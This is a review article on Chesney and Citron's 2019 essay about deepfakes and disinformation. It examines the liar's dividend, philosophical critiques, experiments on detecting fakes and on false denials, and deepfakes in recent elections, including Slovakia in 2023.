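# Chesney and Citron's "Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War" (2019)

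## What the essay argued

A deepfake is a realistic recording or image, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The name comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who gave away software that let anyone with a decent home computer put a celebrity's face on a pornographic performer's body. The practice became widely known in December 2017. *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, appeared in the January/February 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international relations. Chesney and Citron warned that almost anyone would soon be able to make convincing forgeries of speech and action, and that politics and diplomacy would suffer.

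Chesney, of the University of Texas, had co-founded Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Citron had written a book about online abuse, *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace*, and was vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against it. Their essay is short and has no footnotes, but they argue for many of its one-sentence claims at length in a companion law article, *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*. Chesney and Citron (2018) is a draft of that article, dated 14 July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published the finished version, *Deep Fakes* (2019).

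### Generator and discriminator

Chesney and Citron explain deepfakes through the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The generator produces samples, such as pictures of cats, that imitate a collection of real ones. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated pictures and scores each on how likely it is to be real. Based on these scores, training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more. If training goes well, the discriminator eventually does no better than random guessing. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture or video emerges, have since largely replaced GANs.

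The design matters to the argument because a discriminator is itself a detector of fakes, so a forger can in principle train against any better detection method that is published. In their law article, Chesney and Citron quote David Gunning, who managed a detection project at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He thought a GAN given every known detection technique might learn to pass them all. The worry remains with newer diffusion models, which a forger can also tune against a detector.

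### From persuasion to violence

The essay's argument starts from the trust people place in recordings. People learn most of what they know about distant events from others, so they must decide whom to believe. A recording seems to remove this step because, according to Chesney and Citron, it makes viewers firsthand witnesses. They write that smartphones and social media have led people to rely on their own eyes and ears to an unprecedented degree, and anyone who can forge recordings can exploit that trust.

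Chesney and Citron ask the reader to imagine a fake video in which the Israeli prime minister seems to reveal, in a private conversation, a plan for political assassinations in Tehran. Their other examples are an audio clip of Iranian officials plotting to kill Sunni leaders in a province of Iraq and a video of an American general in Afghanistan burning a Koran. Where people are already close to violence, such a fake might set it off even if it were believed for only a few hours.

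Chesney and Citron expected deepfake tools to spread. Dangerous technologies tend to stay rare when they depend on a scarce physical input, as nuclear weapons depend on plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Deepfakes depend on knowledge, which academics want to publish and companies want to sell, and on footage of the victim, which public figures supply daily. The evidence available in 2018 was still modest, and Chesney and Citron knew they were extrapolating from it. They cite a *New York Times* reporter who fed a free program called FakeApp 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic video. He needed help from someone with experience to make a realistic one.

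A fake also needs an audience. For much of the twentieth century, a small number of editors and broadcasters controlled what reached the public. Nobody has that job on social media, and the law article describes several habits that influence what spreads there. In an "information cascade", people stop relying on their own knowledge, assume that others have checked a claim, and pass it on, which makes it look more credible to the next person. People also prefer to share negative and new information. Chesney and Citron cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than accurate stories, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that started them. Human users, rather than bots, were responsible for the difference. Finally, users see mostly what their friends endorse, so a correction seldom reaches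 the people who saw the falsehood.

Chesney and Citron conclude from this that the more salacious a deepfake is, the further it will travel. That is plausible, but retweets measure sharing, and people can share something without believing it, let alone rioting over it. A study of the 2016 US election, cited in one of their footnotes, is another reason for caution, since it found that about a tenth of the public accounted for most fake news consumption.

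Forgery in politics is old. American tabloids used misleading accounts of the explosion of the USS Maine to push the country towards war with Spain in 1898, and the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* circulated for decades. Chesney and Citron consider deepfakes unprecedented because they combine high quality, a persuasive format and resistance to detection, and are available to people who never had such tools before. An affiliate of the Islamic State could recruit with a fake video of an American soldier shooting civilians. Someone trying to inflame tensions in the United States could forge footage of a white policeman on a racist tirade, or of a Black Lives Matter campaigner urging followers to attack. They add that a fake would be hardest to debunk where the audience already distrusts the person in the video.

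The essay gives one sentence to pornographic deepfakes, whose victims were usually women, while the law article spends several pages on them. Yet 96 per cent of the roughly 15,000 deepfakes that the security firm Deeptrace found online in the summer of 2019 were pornographic, as the philosopher Regina Rini reports in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). The essay's discussion of political deepfakes is therefore best read as a forecast.

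### Elections and summits

Chesney and Citron thought the most acute danger was a well-timed forgery on the eve of a vote. In the law article they call such moments "decisional chokepoints", short periods when people make an irreversible decision, so that a falsehood does its damage even if everyone later learns the truth. Their example comes from sport. In 2016, just before the draft in which American football teams pick new players, somebody released a genuine video of a leading prospect, Laremy Tunsil, smoking marijuana through a gas mask. Cautious teams passed him over, and he may have lost as much as $16 million. A fake would have worked equally well, and no later correction could have made the teams pick again.

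Chesney and Citron's political example is an attack that failed. On the eve of the French presidential election of May 2017, hackers whom they identify as Russian released documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, many of them doctored. Macron still won. In the essay, Chesney and Citron say the attack failed partly because the documents were rather boring and partly because French law prohibits election coverage in the 44 hours before a vote. In the law article, they add that poor tradecraft made the attack easy to trace. Macron's team had also planted false documents in its own system, which cast doubt on everything the hackers took. Finally, the hackers timed the release badly, which gave the campaign and the media time to point out the flaws.

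These explanations are in tension. A ban on coverage stops journalists from exposing a forgery as well as from repeating it, so it is hard to credit both the press's silence and its diligence, at least for the same hours. By mixing decoy documents with its own papers, the campaign also gained grounds for disowning the real ones.

Still, Chesney and Citron argue that a more competent operation could have avoided most of these mistakes. If a convincing video of Macron admitting to corruption had appeared on social media 24 hours before the vote, they say, it could have spread quickly and been impossible to debunk in time. Their law article goes further, saying that such interventions, if well enough executed and timed, are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

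Chesney and Citron's law article opens with a fake image that went viral in March 2018. It showed Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. In the genuine picture, the sheet was a shooting target. According to Chesney and Citron, the harm stayed limited because the original was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the fakes were poor. Better software removes the protection that poor quality gave, and a scene invented from nothing has no original to compare it with. Journalists can still pay close attention however good the software is, provided they have time.

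In diplomacy, deepfakes work less directly, through public opinion. The intelligence agencies of capable states can judge how much weight to give a suspicious recording, and may well not be fooled. But if a fake persuades the public that something shocking happened, public anger limits what the government can do, whatever its analysts believe. A deepfake released during a summit might make it politically impossible for one side to press its agenda, or too damaging to announce an agreement. Chesney and Citron point to the 2017 crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which hackers may have fuelled by planting false quotations from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site. Supporting audio would have made the quotations harder to deny. Such a deepfake works only if a government that knows the truth cannot persuade its own citizens of it, so it should work best where trust in government is already low.

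### The liar's dividend

The essay became best known for the idea of the "liar's dividend," which, unlike these other harms, does not require anyone to make a fake. Because the public knows that fakes exist, a person can benefit by falsely calling a genuine recording or report fake. Chesney and Citron give the example of the tape, released during the 2016 campaign, on which Donald Trump brags about groping women. They suggest he could have disputed its authenticity much more easily if deepfakes had been common then.

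The "liar's dividend" is the benefit liars get from dismissing real recordings as fake. Chesney and Citron's law article states outright the paradox that this benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because viewers who have learned to doubt forged recordings can be persuaded to doubt real ones. Warnings about deepfakes, including the essay, therefore help liars a little. Liars also benefit from people's prior beliefs, since those who would rather not accept a damaging recording now have a respectable reason to reject it.

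After reviewing technical and legal remedies and finding none sufficient, Chesney and Citron conclude that democracies must become resilient. This means accepting that audio and video "cannot be taken at face value" while resisting the slide into a world where citizens believe only what flatters them. But a public that thoroughly distrusts recordings would help a lying politician, who could dismiss real ones as fake. Chesney and Citron see this tension but do not explain how to teach people to doubt recordings without encouraging them to believe only what they like.

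Chesney and Citron expect doubt about particular recordings to spread to the news as a whole. People may trust the news less, and journalists may hesitate to use genuine footage of fast-moving events because they fear it could be fake. In their law article, they add that authoritarian leaders gain when truth becomes a matter of opinion, since the most prominent opinions are often theirs.

### Do recordings speak for themselves?

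The whole argument depends on the premise that recordings have a special authority which deepfakes could destroy. Rini defends this premise most carefully. She argues that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, the knowledge people get from one another's word. Sometimes recordings correct testimony directly. In 1974, a tape discredited Richard Nixon's denials about Watergate by showing him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often they influence testimony indirectly, because people speak more carefully about public events when a recording might turn up. In 2017, Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, but produced none. Many observers sided with Comey, who had good reason to be truthful because he knew he might have been recorded.

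Rini fears a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which somebody credibly dismisses an important recording as a deepfake. These disputes can do harm even if nobody believes a forgery. After enough of them, she thinks, people will treat a video much as they treat a painting, as evidence only as good as the reputation of whoever made it. A recording could then no longer settle a conflict between witnesses, because it would count as just more testimony. Speakers who didn't fear being contradicted by a recording would also have less reason to be honest. On this account, the liar's dividend would eventually harm the public more than letting a few people escape scandal would.

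An obvious objection is that people have heard similar warnings before. Reason's *Before People Fretted About Fake Videos, People Fretted About Fake Photographs* describes a 1985 issue of the *Whole Earth Review* that had flying saucers over San Francisco on its cover and an article on digital retouching as "The End of Photography as Evidence of Anything". Photographs continued to serve as evidence of many things. Rini replies that video and audio grip people more than still pictures do, and that machine learning lets a forger who is asked for a second, corroborating recording make one.

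In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) disputes the premise, arguing that viewers were never direct witnesses. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, built and maintained it. Someone who watches a video similarly relies on a practice of filming, editing and publishing, with norms that punish cheats. He supports this with historical evidence. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of its supposed atrocities, posing actors and replacing their heads with those of real communards. American newspapers altered pictures so routinely that in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote "Everybody 'fakes'". News photographs became trustworthy because journalists came to define themselves by their commitment to fact, and "faker" became an insult.

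On this view, deepfakes weaken a practice that was always imperfect, and the damage is a matter of degree. Habgood-Coote argues that if deceptive deepfakes are enough to make recordings worthless as evidence, then past fakery should have done so too, but hardly anyone thinks it did.

Habgood-Coote is persuasive about the history, but it does not entirely support his conclusion. Newspapers could reform themselves because they controlled what got printed. Chesney and Citron complain that nobody now has that control over what circulates, so the remedy that worked around 1900 may not be available. Habgood-Coote also accuses writers on deepfakes, including Chesney and Citron, of treating a social problem as a technological one. That seems unfair to these two, who wrote that it would be "foolish to trust that technology will deliver" a sufficient solution. His observation that convincing deepfakes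 took skill, large image sets and considerable computing power was fair when he made it but has dated quickly.

Later writers have relied less on the fakes being clumsy. Gavin Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that synthetic recordings have become easier to make and harder to tell from real ones, and recommends institutional backstops over digital ones. In a Lawfare podcast, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) place this in the centuries-long history of fakery in audiovisual media. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) make a bolder legal argument in *Deepest Fakes*. They suppose that forgeries will become perfect and cost nothing, and argue that courts can still cope, as they have long coped with lying witnesses, because opposing lawyers probe where each item came from and whether it fits everything else. But a voter on the night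 before an election lacks a court's rules, opposing lawyers and months to examine the evidence, so the institutional reply is weaker against the idea of a decisional chokepoint than against the premise about witnesses. Institutions also need the public's confidence before they can give people confidence in anything else. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* makes this objection and warns that these institutions are eroding.

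Another sceptic, Jeffrey Westling, doubted that realism mattered much. In Techdirt's *Deception & Trust* (2019), published within weeks of the essay, he argued that people decide what to believe online chiefly by who shared it and what they already believe. Participants in one study he cites trusted an article more when it came from somebody they trusted. In his best example, which involves no forgery, many Trump supporters who were shown photographs of the crowd at his 2017 inauguration claimed to see a fuller crowd than the picture contained. If a genuine photograph cannot persuade people who are set against what it shows, a more realistic fake should not persuade them either.

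Chesney and Citron could accept most of this, since their own account of social media relies on cognitive bias. The disagreement is over whether a realistic video adds anything to what a crude caption could already achieve with a willing audience, which is a question for experiments. Westling's example also gives the liar's dividend some support, because it shows how readily people dismiss true images they dislike.

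### What the essay predicted

Chesney and Citron rarely said when any of this would happen, beyond "soon", and they hedged some forecasts more than others. Six of the forecasts are definite enough to test.

1. Nearly anyone with sufficient interest will be able to produce professional-grade forgeries. The only practical constraint will be access to recordings of the person to be imitated.
2. Non-state groups, insurgents and terrorists in particular, will find deepfakes especially useful for depicting their enemies and rousing their followers. States will use them in return.
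3. A well-timed forgery will decide an election. The essay has only that it "could"; the stronger wording, "sooner or later", is in the law article, and with no date attached it is difficult to refute.
4. As awareness of deepfakes grows, public figures caught in genuine recordings will find it easier to cast doubt on them.
5. Trust in news will fall, and journalists will become warier of publishing real footage. This is the most tentative of the six: both halves come with a "may".
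6. Remedies will help without solving the problem. Forensic detection will improve but often come too late, victims will occasionally win in court, and platforms will slowly get better at removing fakes. Digital provenance, a verifiable record of a file's origin and edits, could work in theory, but device makers and platforms are unlikely to adopt it widely enough unless something compels them.

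## What experiments show about fake recordings and false denials

Chesney and Citron expected the liar's dividend to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. Quantifying their reasoning shows that the size of the dividend depends heavily on how common people think fakes are.

### A formula for doubt

Suppose a voter sees a damaging recording of a politician. It has passed a detector, but it carries no record of its provenance. To work out how likely it is to be genuine, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

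probability genuine = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

π is the share of political recordings in circulation that are fake, and c is the share of genuine recordings that carry provenance, assuming nobody can forge it. The detector catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine recordings. The formula gives the chance that the recording is genuine, and the liar's dividend is the remaining chance that it is fake.

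Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If no recording carries provenance, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass the detector, so a recording that passes has about a 96 per cent chance of being genuine, and the dividend is 4 per cent. If 90 per cent of the genuine recordings carry provenance, only 70 genuine ones lack it. The detector passes 66 or 67 of these and the same 30 fakes, so the credibility of a recording that passes without provenance drops to 69 per cent and the dividend rises to 31. Darapaneni and colleagues think this shows the system working, since it gives people a reason to sign their recordings. But someone who secretly films a politician may not want to be traced, and an unsigned recording would then be less credible.

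No voter knows the true value of π, so the dividend depends on the share of recordings the voter believes are fake, which can rise without anyone making another fake. In the example without provenance, a voter who comes to think that 60 per cent of recordings are fake, instead of 30, should put the dividend at 14 per cent instead of 4. If the same voter also decides that detectors do no better than chance, the detector's verdict no longer affects the calculation and the dividend rises to 60 per cent. News coverage of deepfakes could plausibly encourage both beliefs.

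A detector can also help a liar by flagging a genuine item as fake. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine items. If 1 per cent of all items are fake, only about 48 per cent of the items it flags are fake.

The formula describes how a careful reasoner would update their beliefs, and Darapaneni and colleagues concede that most voters do not reason this way. It also treats all recordings alike, but forgers rarely fake dull ones, so fakes may be much more common among scandalous recordings than among recordings in general. Finally, it leaves out the politician's reply. Voters should learn little from a denial, because guilty and innocent politicians both issue denials, but an apology makes it almost certain that the recording is real.

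### Lying about a scandal

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experiments on whether such denials help politicians. Their five online surveys, conducted between February 2021 and November 2022, included 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. Many participants then read a reply written by the researchers. One version used informational uncertainty, claiming that nobody can know what is true when so much is fake. Another used oppositional rallying, blaming opponents and the media for a fabrication and calling on supporters to defend the politician. In four of the surveys, a comparison group saw no reply. All participants then said whether they would support,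 defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

When participants had read about the scandal, both lies raised support for the politician. Across the four surveys, informational uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and oppositional rallying by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the first survey, 44 per cent of readers opposed supporting a politician who stayed silent, against 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the story fake. Schiff and colleagues had expected oppositional rallying to appeal mainly to the politician's own party. It raised support by 0.28 standard deviations there, but also by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

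The results were different for video, which some participants in two of the surveys watched instead of reading a transcript. Each of these surveys tested both strategies against the original footage, and only one of the four tests found a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations for oppositional rallying in November 2022. By then 92 per cent of participants had heard of deepfakes, up from 78 per cent in February 2021, so this could be an early sign of the dividend growing with awareness. But the later survey also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and it drew on a different pool of participants. The wording may also have made the denials of video less effective, because the politician had to claim that somebody forged the footage instead of just saying that the story was false.

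This result is awkward for Chesney and Citron, who were concerned with recordings. In these experiments, recordings could mostly still refute a liar. The liar's dividend appeared when there was only text, and politicians were denying newspaper reports long before deepfakes existed.

In the third survey, Schiff and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing informational uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation beat apologising by 0.10 standard deviations. Its advantage over plain denial was 0.06, which could easily be chance. Claiming misinformation may therefore work only slightly better than plain denial, although Schiff and colleagues note that today's climate of suspicion might be helping plain denials as well.

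How the lies work is also uncertain. In most of the surveys, the lies did not measurably reduce belief in the scandal. In the fifth survey, which asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35. Some participants may simply have liked the politician more for hitting back at the press.

A smaller experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants were asked to imagine seeing it online with the claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely claimed that the video was a deepfake. Participants rated the politicians who lied 1.22 points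 higher on a seven-point scale of leadership ability than those who apologised, a large effect.

Much of that gap may be due to the apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed it, so the liar could be rated higher even if no viewer believed the lie. In Schiff and colleagues' video tests, the alternative to lying was silence, which confirms nothing. Grohmann and colleagues also asked whether the video looked manipulated, and the false claim raised suspicion by nearly a point on a seven-point scale. But they attributed only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point effect to that suspicion. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single question and on a correlation between suspicion and leadership ratings.

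Grohmann and colleagues chose an apology as the comparison because, they argue, politicians could not realistically deny a video before deepfakes. If deepfakes now let politicians lie where they once had to confess, lying gains them the full 1.22 points. But the 0.20 figure is the better guide to how far deepfakes have weakened video as evidence, and it is modest. The participants also had no party loyalty to the politicians and could never vote for them.

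False accusations can lower belief in genuine footage. In a panel of 788 people, Marquart and co-authors found that calling an authentic political video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and the effect lasted three days. Participants found the charge of disinformation, the harsher of the two, less convincing than the charge of misinformation. Neither charge changed their policy preferences.

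### Telling fake from real

Chesney and Citron also feared that people would believe forgeries. In recent tests, viewers have often failed to spot them. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The volunteers spotted 52.6 per cent of the fakes from seven recent generators, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in two other collections, which consist mainly of altered faces and lip movements. They correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the genuine clips as real.

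Detection rates varied widely by generator. The volunteers recognised as fake about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, a commercial system, but only 25.2 per cent of those that LTX 2.3, an openly available system, had made from the first frame of a real video. They also called 24.0 per cent of genuine clips fake, so they effectively could not tell the LTX clips from real ones.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 viewers on silent clips of nature, history and film. The viewers correctly identified 43 per cent of the clips made from a written description and 64 per cent of the genuine ones. Sarfraz and colleagues report a bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but this seems inconsistent with their averages, since viewers called slightly less than half of the clips synthetic and exactly half were. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated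 Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers recognised generated videos of crises 60.3 per cent of the time and mistook real ones for generated 22.8 per cent of the time.

A liar needs people to doubt genuine footage, and participants in all three tests often did. If the DF26 volunteers replace the detector in the formula, with 30 per cent of recordings fake and none carrying provenance, a clip they judge real has about a 79 per cent chance of being real. But people in such tests know they are looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through a phone usually isn't looking for them, and would probably catch fewer fakes and doubt fewer genuine videos. A voter would also have the sound, the source and some knowledge of the speaker to help them judge.

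### Damage without belief

A lie may be little more convincing in a realistic video than in print. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a test with Irish politicians in which video may have been no more effective than plain text. Both results support Westling's doubts about how much realism matters.

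The closest comparison of deepfakes with cheapfakes, which are misleading recordings made without AI, comes from an Austrian experiment reported in *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025). In spring 2023, the researchers showed 802 people one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One contained a genuine clip in which she talked about Christian values. The other three claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Two were cheapfakes. One of them put a false caption on the genuine clip, and the other spliced in her words from other interviews. The last post was a deepfake, made by recording new words with a voice imitator and altering her lips with an app.

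Viewers found the deepfake the least credible of the four, about a point below the genuine clip on a seven-point scale, but it still misled them. Agreement that von der Leyen preferred Christian refugees averaged 3.47 after the genuine clip, 4.01 after the deepfake and 4.25 after the spliced cheapfake. Only the deepfake significantly lowered opinions of her integrity, from 4.06 to 3.54, but the cheapfake's 3.75 was not reliably different from the deepfake's score. Using AI instead of splicing therefore did not measurably increase the false belief, though it may have hurt opinions of her slightly more.

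Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, tracked such damage over time by questioning more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people three times within a week in 2021. In the American fake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an anti-immigrant speech. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that viewers largely recognised both videos as fake yet thought worse of both politicians, especially if they had liked them before. A fact-check straight after the video further reduced belief in it but did not restore the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

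That recovery is reassuring for most of a campaign, but not for its last day. If a correction cannot repair a reputation, which recovers only after several days, a forgery released at a decisional chokepoint could do its harm even if somebody debunked it at once.

The fakes in these experiments were poor by today's standards. Those of Pelosi and Buma had visual glitches and relied on voice actors. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found in tests from 2023 that flaws in synthetic faces and voices made videos less credible, so today's cleaner fakes would probably convince more people. It is less clear whether they would also do more damage to reputations, since viewers in the earlier tests rated politicians lower because of videos they did not believe.

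### Warnings and their side effects

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. In two of their three experiments, American participants watched a fictional local official, John Carter, admit in a bar to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to +3. In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for the deepfake with a notice that that specific video was fake, and −0.29 for a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. The warning thus removed a little over 60 per cent of the fake's influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty.

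Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule out that participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the story, much as a cinema audience judges a character by what an actor says. Adding an attack on the speaker's credibility to a deepfake warning seems to make the warning no more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) tested this with a fake witness who accused someone else of a crime.

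Warnings also affect how people judge genuine videos, which matters more for the liar's dividend. When participants watched the real version of Carter's confession, a general reminder that deepfakes exist cut his guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not make them more likely to call the video a deepfake. The formula cannot account for this, because it assumes that doubt works only through the chance that the recording is fake. A false notice that the real video was a deepfake did increase suspicion, and the guilt rating was then 1.29. In the third experiment, a vegan influencer in Britain confessed to eating meat, and the same kind of false notice did not significantly change either her guilt rating or suspicion of the video.

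Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that warnings about deepfakes made people distrust real videos. Clark and Lewandowsky, summarising such work, say the warnings did not make viewers harder to deceive, and they advise against general warnings. These experiments support Chesney and Citron's suspicion that publicity about deepfakes helps liars somewhat.

### Votes and trust

These experiments did not measure votes. Participants mostly gave their opinions minutes after a single video or denial, with no response from a journalist or opponent. In a real scandal, a rival might produce a second witness or the full tape, which would shrink the liar's dividend. But real politicians also repeat their denials for weeks, with help from allies. Gains on an opinion scale can also translate into few votes. When a politician in Schiff and colleagues' surveys claimed misinformation, supporters of the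 other party typically moved from strongly disagreeing that they would back the politician to disagreeing. Supporters of the politician's own party moved from neutrality to support, which could matter more if it persuaded wavering supporters to turn out.

The evidence for an effect on trust is weaker still. Claims of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence in any of the four surveys that tested this. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, but an apology confirms what the press reported and may have raised trust. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant effect on trust even compared with an apology. Participants who thought the video was fake trusted the media somewhat less, but they may have already distrusted it.

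A survey that shows people a single denial cannot test the gradual loss of trust that Chesney, Citron and Rini feared, especially when few participants trust the media to begin with. In Schiff and colleagues' comparison groups, only 23 to 33 per cent did. A proper test would need people who had not yet heard of deepfakes, but by November 2022 only 8 per cent of the participants in their fourth survey had not heard of them.

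## What has happened in elections and international crises

An experiment can isolate the effect of one video, but it cannot reproduce a campaign. In a real election, researchers cannot isolate a deepfake's effect because they cannot rerun the vote without it. They can still count how many deepfakes circulate and how many people see them.

### How common deepfakes are

Canada held a federal election on 28 April 2025. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images about the election from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. They ran every image through their own detector and used an AI model to sort the flagged ones by apparent purpose. The detector flagged 5.9 per cent of the images overall and 7.9 per cent of those on X.

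Livernoche and colleagues call any AI-generated image a deepfake, including memes and edited logos, so the share of images showing a real person doing something they never did must be smaller than the share they count as deepfakes. Of the flagged images, 49.4 per cent were satirical, symbolic or unrelated to politics. The rest attacked people, hinted at conspiracies, promoted a party, expressed hatred of a group or imitated news photographs.

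On a hand-checked sample from the same platforms, the detector caught 77.9 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of real images. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the true share of fakes is slightly higher than they report. Correcting for both kinds of error supports this, giving about 6.6 per cent overall. But on Bluesky the detector flagged only 2.2 per cent of images, and about a third of those were probably real.

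Few people saw the fakes on X, where AI-generated images drew 0.5 per cent of all views and politically harmful ones drew 0.1 per cent. The average AI-generated image got about a seventeenth as many views as the average image of any other kind. The accounts that posted the most fakes had modest followings, which may explain much of the gap. In the essay's favour, realistic fabrications, though uncommon, drew more views than most other political fakes. The count excludes video and audio, which worried Chesney and Citron most.

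Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. It showed an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave. Rogelberg also reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and that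 more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it.

These totals cover much more than deepfakes. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) includes any visible use of AI, so an artificial handshake that replaces stock footage counts alongside Talarico's monologue. The project's researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and they know they miss some. Since a disclaimer makes an ad easier to find, the true share of undisclosed ads is probably above 70 per cent.

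Paxton's ad ran openly as part of his campaign, and Talarico had time to reply that "they are lying about a candidate in this race". Chesney and Citron had imagined a forgery that appears too late for anyone to answer. Campaigns spend money on what they think works, but nobody has shown that these ads moved votes. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan group, told Rogelberg that the ads may influence even voters who recognise them as AI. The experiment with the fake video of Nancy Pelosi found the same kind of effect.

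### Two forgeries just before a vote

Slovakia came closest to the essay's scenario. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake audio recording spread. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The sound was poor, and the recording came with subtitles and still pictures of the two.

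The journalist Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the deepfake spread on 28 September. The file dates from after 10 am. At 12:05 pm Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel, where it drew over 13,000 views. Around 3 pm Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts, which drew about 50,000 more. The police issued a warning an hour later. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published a rebuttal shortly before 10 pm, and Facebook labelled the video false the same day. One of the fact-checkers put the total at more than 100,000 views, plus another 30,000 from a single Instagram post.

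Progressive Slovakia lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Commentators wondered whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time, partly because Šimečka had led in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The exit polls are also weak evidence because they ask people how they have just voted, so if a recording released two days earlier had changed votes, it should have changed the exit polls as well.

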